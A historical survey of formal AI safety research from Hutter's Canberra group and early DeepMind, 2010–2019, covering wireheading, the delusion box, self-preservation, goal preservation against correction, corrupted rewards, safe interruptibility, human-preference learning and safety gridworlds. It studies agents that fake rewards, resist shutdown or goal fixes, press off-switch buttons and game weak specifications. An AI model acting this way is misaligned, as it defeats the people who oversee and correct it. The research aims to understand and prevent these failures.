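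Thompson samplers avoid this problem. Leike and colleagues used the samplers' optimality in mean to show that, in any computable game with any number of them, the probability that each agent is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1. The agents don't need to know the rules or how many others are playing.

The equilibrium the agents reach may be a bad one, such as endless mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents also learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to moves that nobody has made before. The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

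### The 2025 sequel

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) corrected and extended the 2016 paper in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The team included Taylor and Leike, who was by then at Anthropic. They wrote that the 2016 paper had not stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly. Its proofs concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had asked about Bayesian players in a known game.

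The new paper constructs a class of strategies as well as a class of environments. The strategy class contains every computable strategy and a mixture strategy that gives each member at least some fixed share of its probability. A player who expects opponents to follow this mixture has a best response also in the class. This let Wyeth and colleagues apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to prove that Bayesian players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. They found it surprising that equilibria with random play arise in this way, because nothing in Bayesian decision theory requires a player to randomise.

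They also relaxed the grain-of-truth condition. In known games, a player's beliefs need only give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, while in unknown games they must give positive weight to the true environment itself. The proofs now cover more than two actions per player, and every strategy in the main results is limit-computable.

Wyeth and colleagues used the same tools to answer a question that Catt, Hutter and colleagues had raised in 2023 about Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own future actions. An agent that forms beliefs about its own policy and then acts on them normally runs into the same circularity as two agents predicting each other. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about itself are consistent.

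Both papers rely heavily on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues explain that it selects one consistent solution to the players' beliefs about each other, and that all the players know this solution. Agents built separately, with different approximations of different oracles, would not start with this shared knowledge.

### AIXIjs

John Aslanides, a master's student in Canberra, built a common software framework for the group's agents in his thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017). He did the work between March and October 2016, supervised by Hutter and by Leike, who had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the source code is public. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), which Aslanides wrote with Leike and Hutter, presents the framework and surveys Bayesian agents that learn from their whole history. It cites Orseau's result and the bad priors of 2015 as important flaws in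 AIXI. The three describe the agents as models of rational behaviour in general environments, and caution that they were not designed to be efficient or practical.

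## Wireheading, self-modification and death in formal agents, 2010–2018

AIXI chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. A real machine built on this principle might discover that it could set its reward sensor to the maximum and ignore its task, a behavior called wireheading. Hutter had touched on the problem in his 2005 book. According to the forum wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In 2011 Mark Ring, of IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau made the problem part of the formal theory in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. This paper and its companion, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

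### The delusion box

In the standard theory, the agent's program sits outside the environment, where nothing can read or change it. The companion paper let the agent rewrite its own code and let the environment read that code. The agent could then change itself so that it no longer pursued its original aim, and Ring and Orseau treated this as a kind of death. In the delusion paper, they also gave the agent control over its own inputs.

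Ring and Orseau placed a program, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. Every observation passes through the box, which at first leaves it unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that affects the world and one that reprograms the box. The two researchers compared four agents that plan the same way but have different utility functions, which assign a score to each history.

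| Agent | What earns utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, with half the utility for each step of delay | Feeds itself the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
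| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Leaves the box alone most of the time |

The agents don't know at first that the box exists. Let p be the probability that a reward-seeking agent gives to its existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), since the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using it no later than when

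p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The required probability is two thirds for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. It can be much lower for the goal-seeking agent. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability of 1/128 is enough.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it would make many wrong predictions while learning how a complicated world works, but none about a sequence it writes itself. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for such a sequence, because it learns nothing about the world from its own program's output.

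Ring and Orseau compared the reward-seeking agent's behaviour to drug use, except that this agent keeps its ability to reason. It can also keep observing the rest of the world because it needs to fake only the reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so blind themselves.

Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" with "arguments", and offered proofs only where they could. The results apply to agents that plan to maximise future readings of a reward or goal signal. Training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will plan this way, so the argument doesn't show that every trained system would use a delusion box. Researchers who work with AIXI, however, took the conclusion as a starting point. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites Ring and Orseau for the claim that AIXI eventually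 degenerates into hijacking its reward.

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that utility should depend on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. If the agent's utility function scores the position on a chessboard, a fake picture of a won game gains it nothing, as long as its model represents the picture as fake. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways. For example, an agent that mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

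### Agents that try to survive

Ring and Orseau next let the environment overwrite the agent's code. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where it still has its original code and 0 otherwise.

They then considered a case with only two possible programs, the reward-seeking agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The reward-seeking agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step as long as it keeps its code, but it gets 0 once the environment turns it into the simpleton. Its utility is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's is, so the two agents have the same best policy. The reward-seeking agent acts only to preserve its code, whatever task its designers rewarded.

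This equivalence holds for agents that already know the environment. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect the same behaviour in the limit from agents that have to learn the environment, but did not prove it. The survival agent can also stop exploring too early. If an environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent may decide never to take that action again, even if the action later stops causing deletions. Orseau had used the same argument against AIXI in 2010.

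The other agents are harder to predict. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has to watch for threats if it is to live longer, but watching the world leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it can't investigate anything if the code is destroyed. But it gains no utility from survival alone, so it becomes somewhat more cautious and keeps exploring.

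Even here, the agent's program runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the environment. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's memory as well, and showed that in some such environments only truly random behaviour can be optimal. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment itself computes, within its own limits of time and space, which Legg–Hutter intelligence does not impose.

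### Seeking knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) developed the fourth agent as a model of intelligence that needs no teacher. The agent tries to minimise ρ(h), the prior probability of its history, at some future time. If every candidate environment is deterministic, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that could have produced the history, so a smaller value means the agent has ruled out more candidates.

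Suppose there are four equally likely environments. One action produces the same observation in all four, so ρ(h) stays at 1. A second splits them into two pairs and reduces ρ(h) to ½. A third produces a different observation in each and reduces it to ¼, so the agent chooses the third. Orseau proved that this agent, whose only goal is to explore, is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. AIXI does not meet this standard.

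The objective fails if the environments can be random. Each toss of a fair coin halves ρ(h), so the agent could watch coin tosses forever without learning anything. In 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced it with the expected information gain, which measures only changes in the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. BayesExp and Inq later used the same measure to decide when to explore.

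For example, an agent can either watch a coin that it knows is fair or press a button that reveals which of two worlds it is in, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The coin's outcome is more uncertain, at 1 bit compared with 0.47 bits for the button, but only the button gives the agent information about its world. An agent with the 2011 objective therefore watches the coin, while one with the 2013 objective presses the button. The 2013 agent also avoids inescapable traps, because there is nothing left to learn inside them, and it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

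Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It resists the delusion box, but only because it has no task to fake. Its designers can't direct it towards any other goal, and nothing in its objective stops it from harming people to learn.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Tom Everitt studied these questions during his doctorate in Canberra. He co-wrote three papers, on self-modification, wireheading and death, for a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence.

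In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because they are more likely to be met if its future self shares them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem and found where it fails. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that chooses the agent's next policy or utility function. Whether the agent changes its goals depends on how it values the future.

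Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it plays one game per step, gets a utility of 1 for each win, and gives each game 0.9 times the weight of the one before. It now wins 60 per cent of its games. After the change, it would have no reason to try, and would win only 5 per cent. The table shows how three kinds of agent value the two options, counting from the next game.

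| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current function, with its changed behaviour taken into account | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function. In the worst case, it then aims only to survive so that it can keep receiving its new utility, and it could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent does not change its utility function.

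Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy a realistic agent adopts remains optimal by its original utility function. The agent judges a modification by how well its modified self would do according to that function. If the new policy did worse after even one possible observation, adopting it would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent wouldn't adopt it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

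The theorem assumes an ideal planner that knows exactly what each modification would do. A real system could misjudge a change to its own code, and Everitt and colleagues named learning about such consequences as the next step. They also assumed that the agent can make any modification at any time, which strengthens the result because the agent refrains even when nothing prevents it.

Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility, such as Thompson sampling.

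### Death and the reward scale

An agent that protects its goals has a reason to resist being switched off as well. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this using a technical feature of AIXI. Its candidate environments are semimeasures, so the probabilities of the next observation and reward can add up to less than one. If an environment gives one outcome a probability of 0.5 and the only other outcome 0.4, Martin and colleagues read the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. Without another observation, the agent can't choose another action. (A later reading treats the missing probability as ignorance instead.)

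"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (2016) proves that death, defined as the point after which the agent receives no more percepts, has the same value to the agent as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Designers do not have to program this zero, because outcomes that never happen add nothing to the expected reward. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the range its designers choose for the rewards.

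Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step if it lives. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, death is worth 0, so the agent avoids it. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, life is worth −0.4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. If they subtract 0.5 instead, life is worth 0.1 and the agent still chooses to live, but an agent that expected only 0.3 before the subtraction would choose death.

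In most of reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because it changes all their values equally. Here the constant is added only at steps when the agent is alive, so it can change the ranking. This happens with computable agents too, in ordinary tasks that can end early, where a small penalty on every step teaches the agent to finish quickly. A designer can avoid the effect by including an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

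AIXI also grows more confident that it is safe. Suppose an environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. AIXI's class also includes a safe version of this environment, in which the agent never dies and the other outcomes keep the same relative probabilities. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the dangerous version by 0.9. If the two versions started out equally likely, those odds fall to about 1 to 100 after 44 steps. Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the dangerous version, and the agent can't learn from that. Its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path tends to zero, however dangerous that path is.

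This applies only to risks that the agent takes. An agent that always stays away from a cliff never finds out whether a jump would kill it, so it can go on believing that it would. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal, in the sense that no action could kill it.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using the reward scale as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable of it, so its designers wouldn't have to specify in advance what counts as too capable. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to die would be a considerable design problem.

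The results about growing confidence depend on the agent's model including environments that can end without warning. If the model's probabilities for the next observation always sum to one, as in Veness's context-tree agent, there is no missing probability to interpret as death.

### Learning what the reward stands for

The self-modification theorem implies that the agent will preserve its utility function, but the agent may still corrupt the observations that go into it. A realistic chess agent that maximises its reward, for example, could tamper with the program that reports who won. Defining the utility function on the state of the board avoids this, but such a function is hard to write for goals as vague as making people happy, and harder if the designers can't interpret the agent's internal description of the world.

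Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent treat rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, starting with a prior over possible functions and updating it after each reward. This alone does not prevent wireheading, because after a reward of 1 the agent keeps only the functions that give the current state a value of 1, so it can still maximise its estimated utility by faking the reward.

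In their example, the agent can either play on to a neutral position or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can choose its evidence to favour the goal that is easier to meet. If it deliberately loses and fixes its sensor to report 1, the evidence points entirely to the mistaken function, and losing appears to be worth 1.

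Everitt and Hutter blocked this by allowing only certain actions. For every state s that an action might lead to, and every reward r, they required

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Here B is the probability with which the agent expects to observe r in that state, and C is the total probability of the utility functions that assign the state the value r. If the agent fixes its sensor at 1 and loses, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is 1/3, so the rule forbids the action. With an unaltered sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

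Under this rule, the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the utility function in any particular direction, though what it observes afterwards can change them. Everitt and Hutter compared this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like holding up a picture of milk as you open the door. They proved that the constrained agent values actions by the states they lead to, using its current beliefs about utility, and so gains nothing by faking rewards.

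The proposal's main attraction is that designers don't have to list the forbidden ways of tampering. But they must provide a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's predictions whenever its sensor reports rewards accurately. Everitt and Hutter showed how to derive one from a few states known to be free of tampering. The rule can also miss some faults, such as a sensor that swaps rewards of 1 and −1 in a state where they are equally likely. The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensor, but the agent could still damage it by accident.

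Their test had 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The ordinary agent always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent correctly derived its prior over ten utility functions from two honest states, and under most settings the rule allowed it only actions with an honest sensor. Both the theorem and the test cover a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions as an open problem.

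### Corrupted rewards

By 2017 Everitt was working on a more general model with Hutter and the DeepMind researchers Krakovna, Legg and Orseau. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), they treated wireheading as one of several ways in which an observed reward can differ from the true one. One of their examples was an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had trained on a boat-racing game. It kept circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, which earned it a high score while it lost every race.

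Their model is a Markov decision process in which each state has a true reward, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which is determined by a corruption function. The designers want a high true reward, so regret is measured using true reward alone.

If there are no limits on how observed rewards can be corrupted, an agent can learn nothing about the true reward. Suppose a robot can spend its time in the shower or in the kitchen. In one world, the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and the shower 0. In another, the true rewards are swapped, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same as in the first. A robot that spends a fraction x of its time in the kitchen averages x in the first world and 1 − x in the second, so in one of them it loses at least half of the available reward. The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any set of states and actions, and shows that every policy, whether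 or not the agent is idealised, has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states and assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, a Bayesian agent that maximises observed reward can fail almost completely, and so can one that knows about corruption and tries to maximise true reward. If 100 states are at risk and two of them are corrupt, either agent can lose an average of 0.99 reward per step in the long run.

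Surprisingly, the second agent also fails. After visiting every state, it settles on the one whose reading best suggests a high true reward. But the same readings could come from a world where that state has almost no true reward and the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1. The agent can learn about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it cannot tell from its observations that the reading is false.

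### Richer data and random choice

A possible remedy for this failure is to let the agent learn about a state's reward without being in that state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning. The agent can learn from a person's careful evaluation of a situation it isn't in, from a story describing that situation, or from an expert's choice of action, which can show which of two outcomes is better.

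They proved that the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most one state is corrupt, observing each reward from three states is enough, because at least two of the three observations must be correct, so the majority value is the true reward. The average regret of the Bayesian agent that aims for true reward then tends to zero.

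This works for faults that depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, such as a broken sensor. If the person evaluating the states always makes the same mistake about one of them, all the observations of that state agree and the majority is wrong. Everitt and colleagues judged learning from stories or careful human evaluations safer than learning from an expert's actions, but noted that systematic bias could affect any of the three.

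"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) proposed quantilisation, a method Jessica Taylor had introduced in 2016, for cases where no richer data are available. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there, rather than going to the state with the highest observed reward.

Suppose there are 100 states and at most one is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assumed that for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. With a threshold of 0.9, at least ten states therefore have a true reward of at least 0.9. If the corrupt state gives a false high reading, it is one of at least eleven candidates, and the agent picks it less than a tenth of the time. If it instead hides a high reward, the other candidates are all good. The agent therefore averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its regret is at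 most 0.19 per step. With the best threshold, the bound for q corrupt states out of n is

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

With two corrupt states in 100, it is about 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the Bayesian agents. Raising the threshold improves the good candidates but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt state.

The quantilising agent needs neither a universal prior nor perfect planning, but its environment has to be easy. If only one state in a thousand has a high reward, a random choice among many states will usually miss it. The agent must also be able to inspect every state without falling into a trap, an assumption that was deliberately left out of AIXI's general setting.

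### The field in 2018

In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter described the safety of artificial general intelligence as an emerging field. They included in it how to think about such systems with limited knowledge, when people might build them, what would happen afterwards, and existing public policy. The longest part of the review covers designs for safe systems. Wireheading and self-modification were two of the many problems that researchers had identified by then.

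In June of the same year, when Everitt was already at DeepMind as well as in Canberra, Everitt and Hutter (2018) listed ways in which a reinforcement learner's goals can diverge from its designers'. These included wireheading, delusion boxes, badly specified rewards, and changes between the conditions an agent learned in and those it later meets. Everitt and Hutter suggested a way to remove each source of misalignment and combined these remedies into high-level blueprints. Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, brought together the work of these years, and he later developed causal models of reward tampering.

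The papers contain little information about who funded this research. The self-modification paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local workshops that MIRI supported, but no funder is listed in its acknowledgements or those of the other two 2016 papers. There is also no mention in the three papers of the Australian Research Council grant that supported the 2024 textbook and, according to Hutter, Self-AIXI. DeepMind employed three of the 2017 paper's five authors.

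## The moves to DeepMind and its early safety research, 2010–2019

By the end of 2019, nine people from Hutter's circle, including Hutter, had worked at DeepMind. Legg co-founded the company in 2010, two years after finishing his thesis in Lugano. Orseau was there by 1 June 2016, when MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) announced his work on stopping a learning agent safely. The earliest dated record of Leike at DeepMind is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). For Everitt, it is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which lists both DeepMind and the Australian National University as his employers.

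In the table, "by" marks the earliest of these appearances, so the person may have joined sooner. Where the table gives no date, the date is unconfirmed.

| Researcher | Earlier position | Moved to | Main subject there up to 2019 | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctoral student, IDSIA | DeepMind, 2010 | Leading research, including safety | Founding of the company |
| Joel Veness | Outside collaborator, Sydney | DeepMind, by 2015 | Deep reinforcement learning for games | The 2015 Atari paper |
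| Laurent Orseau | Outside collaborator, Paris | DeepMind, by June 2016 | Safety | MIRI |
| Jan Leike | Doctoral student, Canberra | Future of Humanity Institute, 2016; DeepMind, by June 2017 | Safety | Christiano and colleagues |
| Tom Everitt | Doctoral student, Canberra | DeepMind, by November 2017 | Safety | Leike and colleagues |
| Peter Sunehag | Research fellow, Canberra | DeepMind | Cooperation between agents | |
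| Tor Lattimore | Doctoral student, Canberra | DeepMind | Learning theory | |
| John Aslanides | Master's student, Canberra | DeepMind | Exploration in deep reinforcement learning | |
| Marcus Hutter | Professor, Canberra | DeepMind, 2019 | Universal AI | Hutter |
| Michael Cohen | Researcher with Hutter, Canberra | Oxford, for a doctorate | Theory of safe agents | |

Four of the nine at DeepMind worked on safety, counting Legg, who also had to consider the rest of the company's research. Lattimore worked on learning theory, Veness on games, and the other three on other research. Of the six who had belonged to the Canberra group, only Leike and Everitt made safety their main subject. Hutter continued to work on his earlier subject. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, titled *Marcus Hutter*, he said he saw no difference between compression, understanding and prediction.

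### Why they went

The papers and web pages that date the moves don't give reasons for them. Hutter records his own move in a single line of news. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from the circumstances.

Legg is the obvious link between the group and DeepMind's safety research. He had worked on the theory himself, and he ended his thesis by asking whether building very intelligent machines was a good idea. He is listed last, the usual place for a senior researcher, on two of the safety papers from 2017 and 2018. This is good evidence that he supported the safety work, but it doesn't show that he recruited the people who did it. Everitt wrote the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards with Legg, Orseau and Victoria Krakovna while still based in Canberra, before he joined DeepMind.

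The group's training also suited DeepMind, which had built its reputation on reinforcement learning. Silver, who led much of that work, was one of Veness's co-authors on the first AIXI approximation in 2009. Shared technical interests explain the range of subjects in the table better than a shared concern about safety does.

Canberra had few posts. Hutter's site lists doctoral scholarships and a postdoctoral position as postponed in 2018, and he left the following year. They may have been postponed because money was short, or only because he was already planning to leave. The scarcity of posts explains why people left Canberra, but not why so many chose the same company when there were places elsewhere, such as those Leike and Cohen found at Oxford.

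### Agents that people can interrupt

A reinforcement learner that people sometimes interrupt may learn to prevent the interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

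Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, the agent switches to a fixed interruption policy with probability θ. θ rises towards 1 over time, slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

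Q-learning already has this property. It updates its estimate for an action using the value of the best next action, even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the next action actually taken, so interruptions lower its estimates. In one of the paper's examples, with a discount of 0.5, a route with a reward of 1 per step has a value of 2 without interruptions, and a route with a reward of 0.9 per step that is never interrupted has a value of 1.8. If θ is at least ½, interruptions reduce the first route's value to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa learns to take the second. Orseau and Armstrong corrected this by having Sarsa learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

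The final part of the paper builds directly on the Canberra theory. AIXI was unsuitable because it can stop exploring too soon, so Orseau and Armstrong used Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent, which explores in random bursts. They raised the chance of starting a burst at step t from 1/t to about 1/(2√t), which allowed them to set

θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1)

With natural logarithms, θ is about 0.78 after 100 steps and 0.93 after a million. They proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible, in the weak sense of asymptotic optimality, in every deterministic computable environment. For the proof, they adapted several of the 2011 lemmas and corrected a small mistake in one of them. The paper does not involve neural networks. Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also associated with MIRI, had earlier proposed compensating an agent for an interruption.

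Newspapers wrote about Google's "big red button", but building a switch is easier than training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* treats this as part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building agents that let their creators correct mistakes. The theorem disproves the claim that a highly capable agent must resist interruption, but it doesn't show that the agents people train will accept it. Orseau and Armstrong also left open what to do about interruptions an agent can foresee, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night.

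### Learning a reward from comparisons

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had written the right reward function. For many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI worked with Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic at DeepMind on a way to learn the reward from people who can recognise good behaviour.

Three processes run at the same time in the method of Christiano and colleagues. An agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that a neural network supplies the rewards. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to judge. The reward network then adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices. If its predicted rewards add up to R₁ over the first clip and R₂ over the second, the probability that the person prefers the first is

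e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For totals of 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is similar to the one used for chess ratings. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every such probability at 0.95.

The method averages several reward networks, usually three, each trained on a different sample of the person's answers. The networks predict which item the person would prefer in each of ten times as many pairs as the person will see. The person then compares the pairs on which the predictions differ most. This is only a rough way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

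The team tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to evaluate the results. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signals that an episode had ended, since either could reveal the goal. Contractors read a short description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, generated from the true reward, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. One robot, the four-legged "Ant", learned more from the human comparisons than from the artificial ones, apparently because people had been instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

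The Atari games were harder, and the team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. Each comparison covered two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 0.55 per cent of the 50 million steps in a run. Agents trained on artificial comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward on *BeamRider* and *Pong* but never matched them on *Space Invaders* or *Breakout*. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on artificial ones, or slightly worse. On *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game *Enduro*, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the one trained on the true reward, because random exploration rarely led to overtaking a car, while people rewarded any progress towards it.

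The most striking results were for behaviour that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to backflip repeatedly from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned from 800 comparisons to run on one leg, and an *Enduro* agent learned from about 1,300 to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

The feedback had to continue as the agent changed. In a separate test with artificial comparisons, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward network then captured only part of the true reward, and the agent could exploit what was missing. In *Pong*, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

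The results with human feedback are less certain than those with artificial feedback, because each comes from a single run, while the artificial ones are averages of three or five runs. Members of the team supplied the human feedback for two of the robotics tasks and all the new behaviours. The cost was low, though. The team estimated that an Atari run needed about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage.

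Almost nothing in the method comes from the Canberra theory. Other researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons on simpler problems, and the networks and training algorithms came from deep learning. The paper cites none of Hutter's work. Everitt and Hutter had proposed in 2016 that an agent should learn an unknown utility function, but their agent learned it from rewards rather than human choices. They also had a theorem about tampering, while the new method had no such guarantee. The link to Canberra was Leike, who already had a connection with Christiano. Christiano had helped invent the reflective oracles that Leike used in his 2016 work on games between agents.

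*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an extension by Borja Ibarz and others that first trains the agent on human demonstrations, then treats those demonstrations as better than anything the agent does. A few years later, companies used the same basic method, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

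### Gridworlds

In November 2017, eight DeepMind researchers published a set of small test worlds for safety problems. Four of the researchers, Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Legg, came from Hutter's circle, and the others included Krakovna and Pedro Ortega. Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent usually loses 1 point per step and gains 50 points for reaching a goal.

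Leike and colleagues gave each world a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. The two differ in the first five worlds in the table, which test what happens when designers specify the reward badly. In the last four, they are the same, and the agent faces some other difficulty.

They trained two deep reinforcement learners, A2C and Rainbow (an improved deep Q-network). Each trained for a million steps from 20 random starting points, and they discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

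| World | The problem | What the 2017 agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Half the time, a cell on the route stops the agent, but a button disables it | A2C pressed the button; Rainbow didn't |
| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box into a corner for good | Both took it |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present | Both took it when unsupervised |
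| Boat race | Moving back and forth over one marker pays as much as completing laps | Both went back and forth |
| Tomato watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Whisky and gold | Whisky pays 5 but makes the agent act at random 90 per cent of the time | Rainbow drank it |
| Lava | After training, the bridge across the lava shifts by one cell | Average returns of −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow |
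| Friend or foe | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which box holds the reward | A2C did well in all three cases; Rainbow eventually did badly against the enemy |
| Island | Water destroys the robot, which can sense how far away it is | Both learned the route but entered the water more than 100 times |

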